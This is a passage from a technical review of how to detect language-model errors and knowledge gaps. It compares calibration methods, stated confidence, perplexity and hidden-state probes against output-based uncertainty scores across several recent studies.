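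But the error remains large on Natural Questions and SQuAD, at 0.21 to 0.32 even with the base model's ratings. Averaging token probabilities may be part of the reason. If the four tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.3, 0.95, 1 and 0.95, the average is 0.80, although the probability of the whole name is only 0.27. Once a model has guessed the start of a name, the remaining tokens are easy to predict, so they raise the average. The theory of calibration over meanings does not predict that this average will be calibrated.

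The Brier scores suggest that BaseCal mostly corrects the overall level of confidence on free-form questions. Miscalibration contributes at least the square of the ECE to the Brier score. If BaseCal were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, the rest of the score should be lower with BaseCal-ReEval than with the model's own probabilities. The difference is less than 0.01 in 11 of the 12 free-form comparisons. On MMLU, the rest of the score is about 0.05 lower with BaseCal-ReEval, so the base model may separate right answers from wrong ones better there.

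Tan and colleagues also show that answers above a fixed confidence threshold are more accurate with BaseCal-Proj. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because lowering every confidence score would also leave fewer and probably more accurate answers above the threshold. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of answers with each method.

### Where the calibration is lost

Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not remove all calibration information from the model, because a linear map can recover much of it from the hidden states. Applying this map and then the base model's output matrix is equivalent to applying a single new output matrix, so the same hidden state gives overconfident probabilities through one matrix and better calibrated ones through another.

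Even after post-training, the model's full token distribution usually determines the normalised hidden state, so it should contain much the same information in another form. The problem arises when a method treats the probability of the chosen token as the probability that the answer is correct.

On multiple-choice questions, a much simpler correction works nearly as well as BaseCal-Proj. DACA (Luo and colleagues, 2025) fits a single temperature using questions on which the base and post-trained models choose the same option. Its ECE on MMLU is 0.05 to 0.07, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for BaseCal-Proj. Most of the miscalibration on these questions therefore seems to come from a fairly uniform sharpening of the probabilities.

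A temperature fitted to correctness labels does best on the free-form questions, but it adapts to the accuracy on one dataset. When Tan and colleagues applied it to other datasets, its ECE rose by 0.089 on average, while BaseCal-Proj's hardly changed. This is good evidence that the map learns more than the average accuracy on its training questions.

### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence as a number or phrase. In the BaseCal tests, stated confidence had a lower average ECE than token probabilities (0.29 versus 0.37) but was unreliable. On Natural Questions, for example, its ECE was 0.20 for Olmo 2 and 0.47 for Qwen2.5.

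Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report a worse result. They asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. The models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, especially about plausible inventions such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Stated confidence still carried some information, since reversing the score would give 0.64 to 0.72. The pattern could differ on a test set with fewer questions designed to make models invent answers.

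One study's main experiment used 100 factual questions and 100 unanswerable ones, with four instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. Checking the 30% of answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, but choosing which answers to check by their length raised it to 87.6%, so an observer with only the text could get most of the benefit. Entropy failed on citations, where the models produced invented references with more confidence than real ones.

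Mason and Anand argue that text alone cannot show whether a model is honest about what it knows. They imagine a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto, who exists in one world but not in another. A model that receives only the question gives the same distribution of answers in both worlds, so it cannot be relied on to answer in the first and abstain in the second. This proof gives no reason to prefer entropy, however, because entropy would also be the same in both worlds.

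Reinforcement learning can make a model more certain of an answer without making the answer more likely to be right. The overconfidence that follows post-training is evidence against the argument that standard training prevents a model from changing its entropy without affecting its correctness.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) compares the percentages a model prints with the probabilities it assigns to phrases. After reading a patient's record, a model might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A reworded prompt might change these to 0.20 and 0.40, but the combined probability of an urgent case is still 0.60. Dixon adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning and uses separate data to calibrate the totals. With two models and text based on US economic data, the calibrated totals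 worked better than the printed percentages. The task was to draw conclusions from evidence in the prompt, so it does not test whether the estimates reflect facts the model lacks.

### Surprise without words of doubt

In post-trained models, it is hard to tell whether poor stated confidence comes from pretraining or from later training. Chen, Lian and colleagues avoid this problem in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) by training a small model, with 318 million parameters, from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training.

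The test measured the model's perplexity on three groups of 92 descriptions of historical events. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a higher value means the model assigned the text a lower probability per token. Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones, such as an order to conquer the Arab Empire. It was 132.8 for real events with a fictional detail, such as a poet who passes the imperial examination and then presents the art of flying.

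The model's wording showed a different pattern, with phrases of doubt in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the training texts, where officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. They call the difference suggestive, because it comes from seven checkpoints of a single training run.

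They repeated the experiment with four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models, all without post-training. In the GPT-2 models, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose with model size, from 1.70 to 2.51. The two smaller Japanese models had higher perplexity on real events than on invented ones, though not significantly so, and the largest had lower perplexity on real events. None of the seven models' answers expressed significantly more doubt when the questions were unfamiliar, but this test used only 10 to 30 questions per model.

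These results are good evidence that pretraining alone does not teach small models to express uncertainty in words. They are weaker evidence that perplexity reveals missing facts, because Chen and colleagues measured it on prompts they had written, not on the models' own answers. Familiar phrases could also explain part of the difference in perplexity. The phrase for one real event, a general's march from Longxi, appears 40 times in the training data, while the phrase for the invented Arab campaign never appears. A stricter test would compare true and false statements made from equally common phrases.

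### What calibration implies about missing knowledge

Calibration over meanings shows that a base model's answers vary more on sets of questions where it knows less, but not that they vary more on each question where it lacks the fact. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70 right. It might partly remember all 100 facts, or it might have learned 70 of them and picked up something false about the other 30, with the same confidence in each case. Either way, it is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but in the second case its uncertainty is no higher for the 30 facts it lacks than for the 70 it learned.

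The mechanism that Nakkiran and colleagues propose has the same limitation. To become calibrated, a model must be able to predict its own answers and adjust their probabilities to match how often answers of that kind are right. It does not need to represent which answers are wrong.

Calibration even requires some confident errors. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.95, about 50 must be wrong. If the model learned to recognise those 50 and lowered its confidence in them to zero, but left the rest unchanged, its expected calibration error would rise from zero to about 0.05, because the other 950 answers would all be right but still have a confidence of 0.95.

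## Error detection from outputs and from hidden states

Hidden states might show which answers are wrong even when a calibrated confidence score does not. If so, some usable information about errors probably doesn't reach the output text.

Several papers report that errors are easier to detect from hidden states than from outputs. Many of them, however, compare an untrained entropy score with a hidden-state probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The probe's advantage then comes from the labels as well as from the hidden states.

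Labels can help a lot even if the probe learns nothing about individual facts. Suppose again that a model answers 500 geography questions with 450 right and 500 medical questions with 150 right. A probe that has only learned to recognise medical questions gives all medical answers the same high risk score and all geography answers the same low one. Of the 240,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, it scores the wrong answer as riskier in 157,500 and ties on 75,000, so its AUROC is 0.81. An entropy score isn't trained on labels, so it can't be adjusted for this model's weakness in medicine.

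To compare outputs and hidden states fairly, researchers should train the same kind of detector on each. They should also measure how well a detector performs when given only the question.

### The same probe at every stage

Liang and colleagues trained matching probes at the four stages they distinguish. They gave three models 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA (short questions about named entities) and MMLU. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 20 more times with sampling. They then built four sets of features, each of which includes all the earlier ones:

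1. Meaning: eight numbers from the answers after grouping by meaning, such as the semantic entropy, the number of groups and the share of the largest group.
2. Token distribution: ten more numbers from the probabilities behind the greedy answer, such as mean token entropy and the margin between the top two logits.
3. Hidden state: the vector at the answer's last token in layer 17, compressed to 128 numbers for the Qwen models and 512 for Llama.
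4. Component updates: attention statistics and the size of each layer's update, also compressed.

On each set they trained a logistic regression followed by a small neural network to predict whether the greedy answer was wrong. For MMLU, they used only the logistic regression. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

| Model and dataset | Meaning | + Token distribution | + Hidden state | + Component updates |
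|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, PopQA | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, MMLU | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, PopQA | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, MMLU | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
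| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PopQA | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The hidden state clearly helps for the instruction-tuned Qwen model on both sets of open questions. On PopQA, it reduces the share of misranked pairs from 7.1% to 3.5%. For the other two models, the gain on open questions is only 0.004 to 0.008, and on MMLU it is close to zero for all three. Differences this small may be noise. In one case, adding the component updates lowers the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.960, even though the larger set of inputs contains everything in the smaller one.

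Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. Results from the two Qwen models support this, since the gap is about six times as large in the tuned version. The suggestion also fits the BaseCal result that a linear map can recover better-calibrated probabilities from a post-trained model's hidden states. But the instruction-tuned Llama model has almost no gap, so tuning doesn't always produce one.

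Because the feature sets are nested, these figures show what a hidden state adds once 20 sampled answers are available. Someone who wants to avoid sampling would need to know how well a probe does with the hidden state alone, which these figures don't measure.

### Where the extra signal comes from

The gap between the second and third stages does not directly measure what the output projection discards. The hidden state comes from layer 17, so later layers may have changed the signal before the projection. The comparison also uses only ten summary statistics of the token distribution, although the full distribution usually determines the normalised hidden state.

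Liang and colleagues tested whether the unembedding matrix was responsible by splitting the last token's hidden state into two parts, one along directions that the matrix weights heavily and one along directions that it weights lightly. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 3,439 of the 3,584 directions account for 99% of the matrix's variance. The remaining 145 directions contain 22% of the hidden state's squared length, compared with 4% for the corresponding part in Llama.

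A probe trained only on the part of the hidden state that the unembedding reads weakly predicted errors well, but a probe on the whole hidden state was barely better than one on the strongly read part. The weakly read directions, which resemble those that entropy neurons write to, therefore contain a signal that is also available in the strongly read part. Because most of what the probe uses lies in directions that the unembedding passes on, the extra signal in the hidden state is more likely lost after layer 17, or when ten statistics replace the whole distribution, than in the unembedding. A probe trained on the log probabilities of a few thousand tokens could distinguish these two explanations.

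Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, which removes differences in wording. On TriviaQA, 59% to 67% of questions had sampled answers that expressed one meaning in different words. The amount of this variation was only weakly related to correctness, so removing it discards little useful information.

The hidden state helped most with confident errors. Liang and colleagues tested the probes only on answers above a confidence threshold, which they raised in steps. As the threshold rose, the advantage of the hidden state grew on the open questions, but on MMLU the ranking of the stages did not hold. Detection scores fell at every stage. Part of that decline comes from the metric, the area under the precision–recall curve. Its chance level is the share of wrong answers, which is lower among confident answers.

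Standard uncertainty scores never did better than the probe at the same stage, and they usually did worse. Semantic entropy came close to its probe. Mean token entropy missed more errors, as did INSIDE, which measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers vary. On MMLU, INSIDE fell to chance because the sampled answers had nearly identical hidden states. A score that uses hidden states can therefore do worse than a well-designed score that uses only outputs.

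### Larger gaps in earlier work

The best-known claim of a larger gap comes from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let four Mistral and Llama 3 models answer freely and trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to detect errors in ten datasets. How well the probes worked depended heavily on which token's hidden state they used. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, and a probe works best on the hidden state at that word. The researchers used another model to find these exact answer tokens.

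The table compares their probes with their best output score, the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens.

| Model and dataset | Output score, exact answer | Probe, last generated token | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Winobias | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
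| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The gap on TriviaQA is 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama, much larger than most of the gaps in the matched comparison. But the output score is untrained, so some of the difference may come from the probe's training. In two of the six rows, the output score at the exact answer beats a probe at the last token, so a comparison also has to use the same position within the answer for both methods.

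The gaps are by far the largest on Winobias, which tests whether a model assigns pronouns to people according to gender stereotypes. A model that follows stereotypes makes systematic mistakes, and a probe, unlike an untrained score, could learn to recognise the sentences that go against those stereotypes. Winobias doesn't depend on recalling a stored fact, so its results are the least informative about what the model does not know.

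Orgad and colleagues then asked what kind of error a hidden state reveals. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. A probe on the greedy answer's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer. The probe was therefore much less able to detect consistent errors, which sampling misses, than scattered answers, which sampling already reveals.

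They also used the probe to choose among the 30 answers, which raised accuracy on all the tasks they examined. For some types of question the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points, which they interpret as a disconnect between the model's internal encoding and its behavior. The overall improvement supports this interpretation, but the largest gains partly follow from how they defined the types. If a question counts as "mostly incorrect" because one wrong answer makes up at least half the samples, majority voting must fail on it, and any method that sometimes picks a different answer will look better.

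### Ranking candidate answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, test a stronger claim, that models store facts that their outputs do not reveal. They measure knowledge by how well a score ranks candidate answers to the same question. If $A$ is the set of correct candidates, $B$ is the set of incorrect ones and $S$ is the score, then

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(a) > S(b)\big]$$

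This is the share of pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher, with ties counting as failures.

They asked three models roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and added the reference answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions. One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored the candidate answers. Each score in the third column is the probability the model gives to the word "True" after reading a proposed answer.

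| Candidate | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

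In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any output score. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, 70% of pairs rather than 50%) and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

Ranking candidates is a different test from error detection. In ranking, the question stays fixed, so recognising hard questions doesn't improve a probe's score. The probe that only recognises medicine has an AUROC of 0.81 for errors, but its $K$ is zero because it gives every candidate for a question the same score. A probe can also rank candidates well but detect errors poorly. The probe in the Volvo example ranks every pair correctly, but it gives the best answer, "Volvo Buses", only 0.465. If it gave a wrong answer to another question 0.6, error detection based on these scores would rate that wrong answer as more likely to be correct than "Volvo Buses".

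Gekhman and colleagues make a good argument that ranking is better evidence of factual knowledge, because a model may represent that an answer is doubtful without having stored the right one. For the same reason, their 40% figure does not estimate how much better hidden states are than outputs at detecting errors in the answers a model actually gives.

Their comparison also favors the probe, because they trained it on labelled answers to other questions but did not train the output scores. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible score based on token probabilities, but they tested only three such scores. A detector trained on the full token distribution would count as external under their definition, and it could in principle recover much of the information that a last-layer probe uses.

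The way researchers ask for an output also makes a large difference. When the model was asked to check its answer, the probability of "True" beat the other output scores in every setting, which explains why Llama's gap is so small. Outputs from this check therefore provide some of the information that seems hidden when only the answer's probability is considered.

The probe sometimes identified a correct answer that a model almost never gives. In 7.2% of the questions, it ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, even though that answer had a probability below 0.01 and none of the 1,000 samples was right. This evidence is stronger when there are more wrong candidates. A random score would put the right answer first one time in five with four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, but almost never with 200.

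If the probe has found stored facts, a high uncertainty score from the model's outputs would correctly indicate that the model is unlikely to answer these questions correctly. But the cause would be failed retrieval, and more training text on the fact might not be the right fix.

Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly. It got 23.7% of the questions right on average, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sampled answer and 21.2% for greedy decoding. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but a real system wouldn't have that answer.

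### How much comes from the question

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests whether probes detect information about the model's state or only about the question. The probes use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They are compared with baselines that use only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. The benchmark has 784 questions, including 153 on obscure facts that probably appeared in the training text.

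On Qwen3 1.7B, a probe on the hidden state predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best question-only detector. The probe was 3.0 points better on questions about events before the training cutoff and 2.5 points worse on the obscure facts. The results varied by about 3 to 6 points between splits of the data, so these differences may be noise. The obscure facts are the closest match to knowledge gaps, because the model failed on two thirds of them, but 153 questions are too few to rule out a modest signal.

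Results differed in other models. On balanced samples from PopQA, the hidden state of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3 1.7B. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3 4B, which is larger than both, gained only 5.8. Llama's margin on TriviaQA was also more than twice Qwen's. A probe may therefore rely mostly on information about the question in one model and on something much more informative in another of similar size.

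These comparisons do not settle whether hidden states detect errors better than outputs do, because the baseline contains no output probabilities. On Kazei's benchmark, the typical token probability in Qwen's answers was about 0.90 for right answers and 0.86 for wrong ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The missing comparison is with a trained detector that combines this confidence with the question features.

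The hidden states were better at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer. Among questions that ended in a refusal or a wrong answer, they added 7.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei explains that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so some signal of the refusal must exist just before the first word. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent that. In Qwen, the refusal probe mainly detected that the model was about to begin its response with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff".

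In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) adds output confidence to the controls. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It attempted synthetic logic puzzles, and a linear probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. The test covered only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

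At first the gap looked enormous, with an AUROC of 0.758 for the probe and 0.515 for token confidence. But longer proofs go wrong more often, and token confidence contains little information about proof length. On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin therefore added facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof:

| Information given to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
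| Token confidence and puzzle features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The gain from hidden states fell from 0.153 to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Some of the reduction may come from a change in method. Earlier versions of the detector compressed the output features together with 24,576 hidden-state numbers, which left the output features with almost no weight. A combined detector may therefore appear to gain nothing from output confidence because compression removed that information.

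The results at the end of the reasoning are similar in size. On grade-school mathematics problems, a detector that used length and token confidence had an AUROC of 0.731, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.797. But Kirin points out that this test is flawed because the researcher cut the text where the reference number first appeared, so where it ended depended on whether the answer was right.

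### Several attempts at the same problem

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs of logic answers, Kirin's probe gave the right answer a better score 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token confidence and puzzle features. The probe's scores therefore reflect something besides difficulty.

Much of the probe's signal was also present in the text. A simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. The wrong attempt usually reached its final answer sooner, and the probe did well mainly on those pairs. When the right attempt reached its answer first or at the same time, the probe ranked only 52% of pairs correctly. The probe may have detected a style of reasoning that tends to end early rather than the particular mistake.

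The result did not clearly extend to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of the pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics and 57% in a related Ouro model, both within the margin of error of chance. When several finished samples were available, adding the early probe to their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain. This is consistent with the small gains Liang and colleagues found once a detector had 20 samples.

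Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, made similar comparisons with computer programs, using unit tests to check which were correct. Most of their models are diffusion models, which revise a partly masked text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. In DiffuCoder, one of these, a probe had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for token entropy. In Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, against 0.703 for the log probability of the program.

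The comparison favored the probe over the output scores. Only the probe used labels, and the researchers chose its best layer using the same results they reported. It still had no consistent advantage. But there were only 19 problems for DiffuCoder and 56 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which is very little data for finding a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the probe might have done better with more examples.

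The probes responded to more than programming style. When Miglani and colleagues made tiny changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, a DiffuCoder probe had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69 for distinguishing programs that still passed their tests from those that failed. Hidden states can therefore contain information about correctness even when the token probabilities are just as useful.

### Transfer to new tasks

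A probe should work on questions unlike those in its training data if it has learned a general sign of missing knowledge, but not if it has only learned which topics are difficult.

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their datasets and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which earlier work had taken as evidence of a universal representation of truth. But the probes mostly had little or no advantage over the best output score, which needed no training data from either dataset. In these cases, a user would lose little by ignoring the hidden states.

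Even the raw transfer figures overstate how well the probes transfer. The researchers chose the best layer and token for each target dataset, which requires labels from that dataset. They also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, on the grounds that the probe had found a signal in the reverse direction. Someone who used that probe on a new task without labels would tend to trust wrong answers over correct ones.

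Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills. They carried over among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require recalling facts, and separately among tasks that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness. Models may therefore have a signal specific to factual recall, which is more encouraging for detecting knowledge gaps than the overall result. However, datasets of trivia questions also share topics and phrasing, which could help a probe that relies only on the question.

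On new datasets, the hidden-state probes that Braun and colleagues tested lost more AUROC than TriLens, a detector that uses only entropies. TriLens's simpler features may explain the difference, since a detector with fewer inputs has fewer chances to learn the peculiarities of one dataset, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Kazei found the strongest transfer in Llama 3.2 3B. A probe trained on one of three datasets (Kazei's benchmark, PopQA and TriviaQA) and tested on another kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome. Transfer collapsed in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. This comparison doesn't subtract the transfer that an output score could explain, which was most of the apparent transfer in the 2024 experiments, so the Llama probe might be detecting information that token probabilities provide equally well.

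Post-training could explain why Llama differs. Its developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. The published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma include no such step. This training might make a failure to recall a fact easier to read from the hidden state, because the model would need that signal to refuse the right questions. Running the same probes on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B would test whether the signal was there before post-training.

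## Confident errors and the limits of internal signals

Token entropy, sampling and probes all do worst on errors that a model makes confidently. Some of these errors occur because the model lacks a fact, but others occur even though it has stored the right answer.

When a model lacks a fact, it may spread its probability over many guesses. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Brenda Johnston, a person the model has learned nothing about. Asked where she was born, the model might guess Portland, but it would give many other cities about the same probability.

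A strong association can instead lead the model to a single wrong answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, note that people with surnames ending in "kov" were often born in Russia. A model asked where an unfamiliar Bulgarian named Petkov was born might confidently answer "Moscow".

A model may also answer incorrectly even when it has the fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports that an instruction-tuned Mistral model could name the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. When the same question followed a message in the voice of a schoolchild, the model answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

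| Case | Ideal knowledge-gap score | Ideal error score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing, many guesses (Johnston) | High | High | High |
| Fact missing, strong association (Petkov) | High | High | Low |
| Fact stored, confident wrong answer (Harry Potter) | Low | High | Low |

Low entropy is misleading in the Petkov case because the model lacks the fact. For the Harry Potter question, it correctly indicates no knowledge gap, but it doesn't help anyone catch the mistake. A perfect knowledge-gap score would therefore miss some errors. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "delusion" for any wrong answer above a belief threshold, which puts both kinds of confident error in one category.

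Entropy can also be low when a model correctly admits that it doesn't know something. A model post-trained to say "I don't know" may do so with near certainty. Mason and Anand note that entropy can't be used to tell such a refusal from a confident right answer, so it becomes less useful as models learn to decline.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the token distribution changed. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ is the one with the name blocked, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

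$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if this divergence is above the average for right answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then compared how the model produced each type of answer. At each layer, they corrupted the hidden states at the name, blocked attention from the name to the last token, or corrupted the hidden state at the last token. The interventions that most affected correct answers also affected associated hallucinations, while unassociated hallucinations changed much less. They acknowledge that the attention result follows from how they sorted the answers, but they regard the other two results as independent evidence.

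The hidden states had a similar pattern. In Llama's early layers, the last-token states for different questions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the average had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, because information about each person had moved the states apart. Among unassociated hallucinations, it had fallen only to about 0.5. When the model has stored little about a person, its hidden state apparently depends more on the wording that the prompts share.

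These are the AUROCs for separating each type of hallucination from right answers. The first two rows use trained probes.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
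| Agreement of five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model could use the same association between Barack Obama and Chicago to give a right answer about where he taught law and a wrong one about where he was born.

Part of the contrast in the table comes from the sorting rule. Without the name, a model might spread its probability over hundreds of possible fathers. Suppose the name adds one strong candidate without changing the relative probabilities of the others. The divergence is then about 0.53 nats if that candidate's probability is 0.9, but only 0.07 if it is 0.2. The rule therefore tends to select confident errors, which the answer's probability unsurprisingly fails to detect. The hidden-state probe still reached 0.69 on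 Llama's associated hallucinations, so hidden states contain some information about these errors that the probability doesn't.

The high scores for unassociated hallucinations also need careful interpretation, because a probe could get most of its score by recognising obscure names. Page views for a person's Wikipedia article, which require no access to the model, detected these hallucinations in Llama with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe that relied on obscurity would still be useful for finding knowledge gaps, but it would fail when the model lacks a single detail about a famous person.

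Errors about famous people are also more often associated hallucinations, the type that is hard to detect. In the group with the most page views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones, so about three in ten errors were associated. In the least viewed group, the figures were 1% and 94%.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while still answering those it had gotten right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. That was about the same as its refusal rate for questions it had previously answered correctly, 29.5%. Training it on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

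The sorting rule doesn't check whether the model could have answered another version of the question correctly. Associated hallucinations may therefore include cases where the model lacks the fact, as with Petkov, and cases where it has stored the fact but failed to use it, as may happen with Obama's birthplace.

### Models trained on invented people

Researchers can remove this ambiguity by controlling a model's training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) recommends synthetic biographies because no fact in them follows from any other, so a model can answer only by recalling its training data. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of text but added a shortcut.

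Wang and colleagues generated 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and trained small models on 10,000 of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They tested perplexity, two entropy scores, an attention score and linear probes as hallucination detectors. Some worked well at $\rho = 0$, but all had deteriorated sharply by $\rho = 0.9$. The same happened when they trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the synthetic biographies.

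A calculation shows why entropy should fail to track what the model does not know. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and the model has never read about the person in question. At $\rho = 0$, its best prediction gives each city 1%, for an entropy of 4.61 nats. At $\rho = 0.9$, the model has still never read about the person, but its best prediction gives the surname's usual city 90.1% and each other city 0.1%, which lowers the entropy to 0.78 nats.

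The low entropy is also justified, because the guess will be right about nine times in ten. Nothing in the training text shows that the tenth person is an exception, so no probe of the model's internal signals, however good, could identify that error.

A signal could still distinguish people the model has read about from people it hasn't. Wang and colleagues analyse this in kernel regression, a simplified setting. If the model memorises every training example separately, unseen cases are trivial to detect, but it can't generalise. To generalise well, it must learn the correlation, which makes it confident about unseen cases too.

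Their refusal experiments suggest that the conflict also affects language models. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As $\rho$ rose, the models refused less often and also recalled less about people in the training data. Larger models had the same problem.

To test ordinary models, Wang and colleagues measured how often the entities in a SimpleQA question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and three open models were more confident and more consistent when this overlap was high. On the two smaller open models, most detectors were barely better than chance in the highest-overlap group. However, entities also appear together because of true facts, so this measure can't distinguish a misleading association from knowledge.

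### Wrong answers despite knowledge

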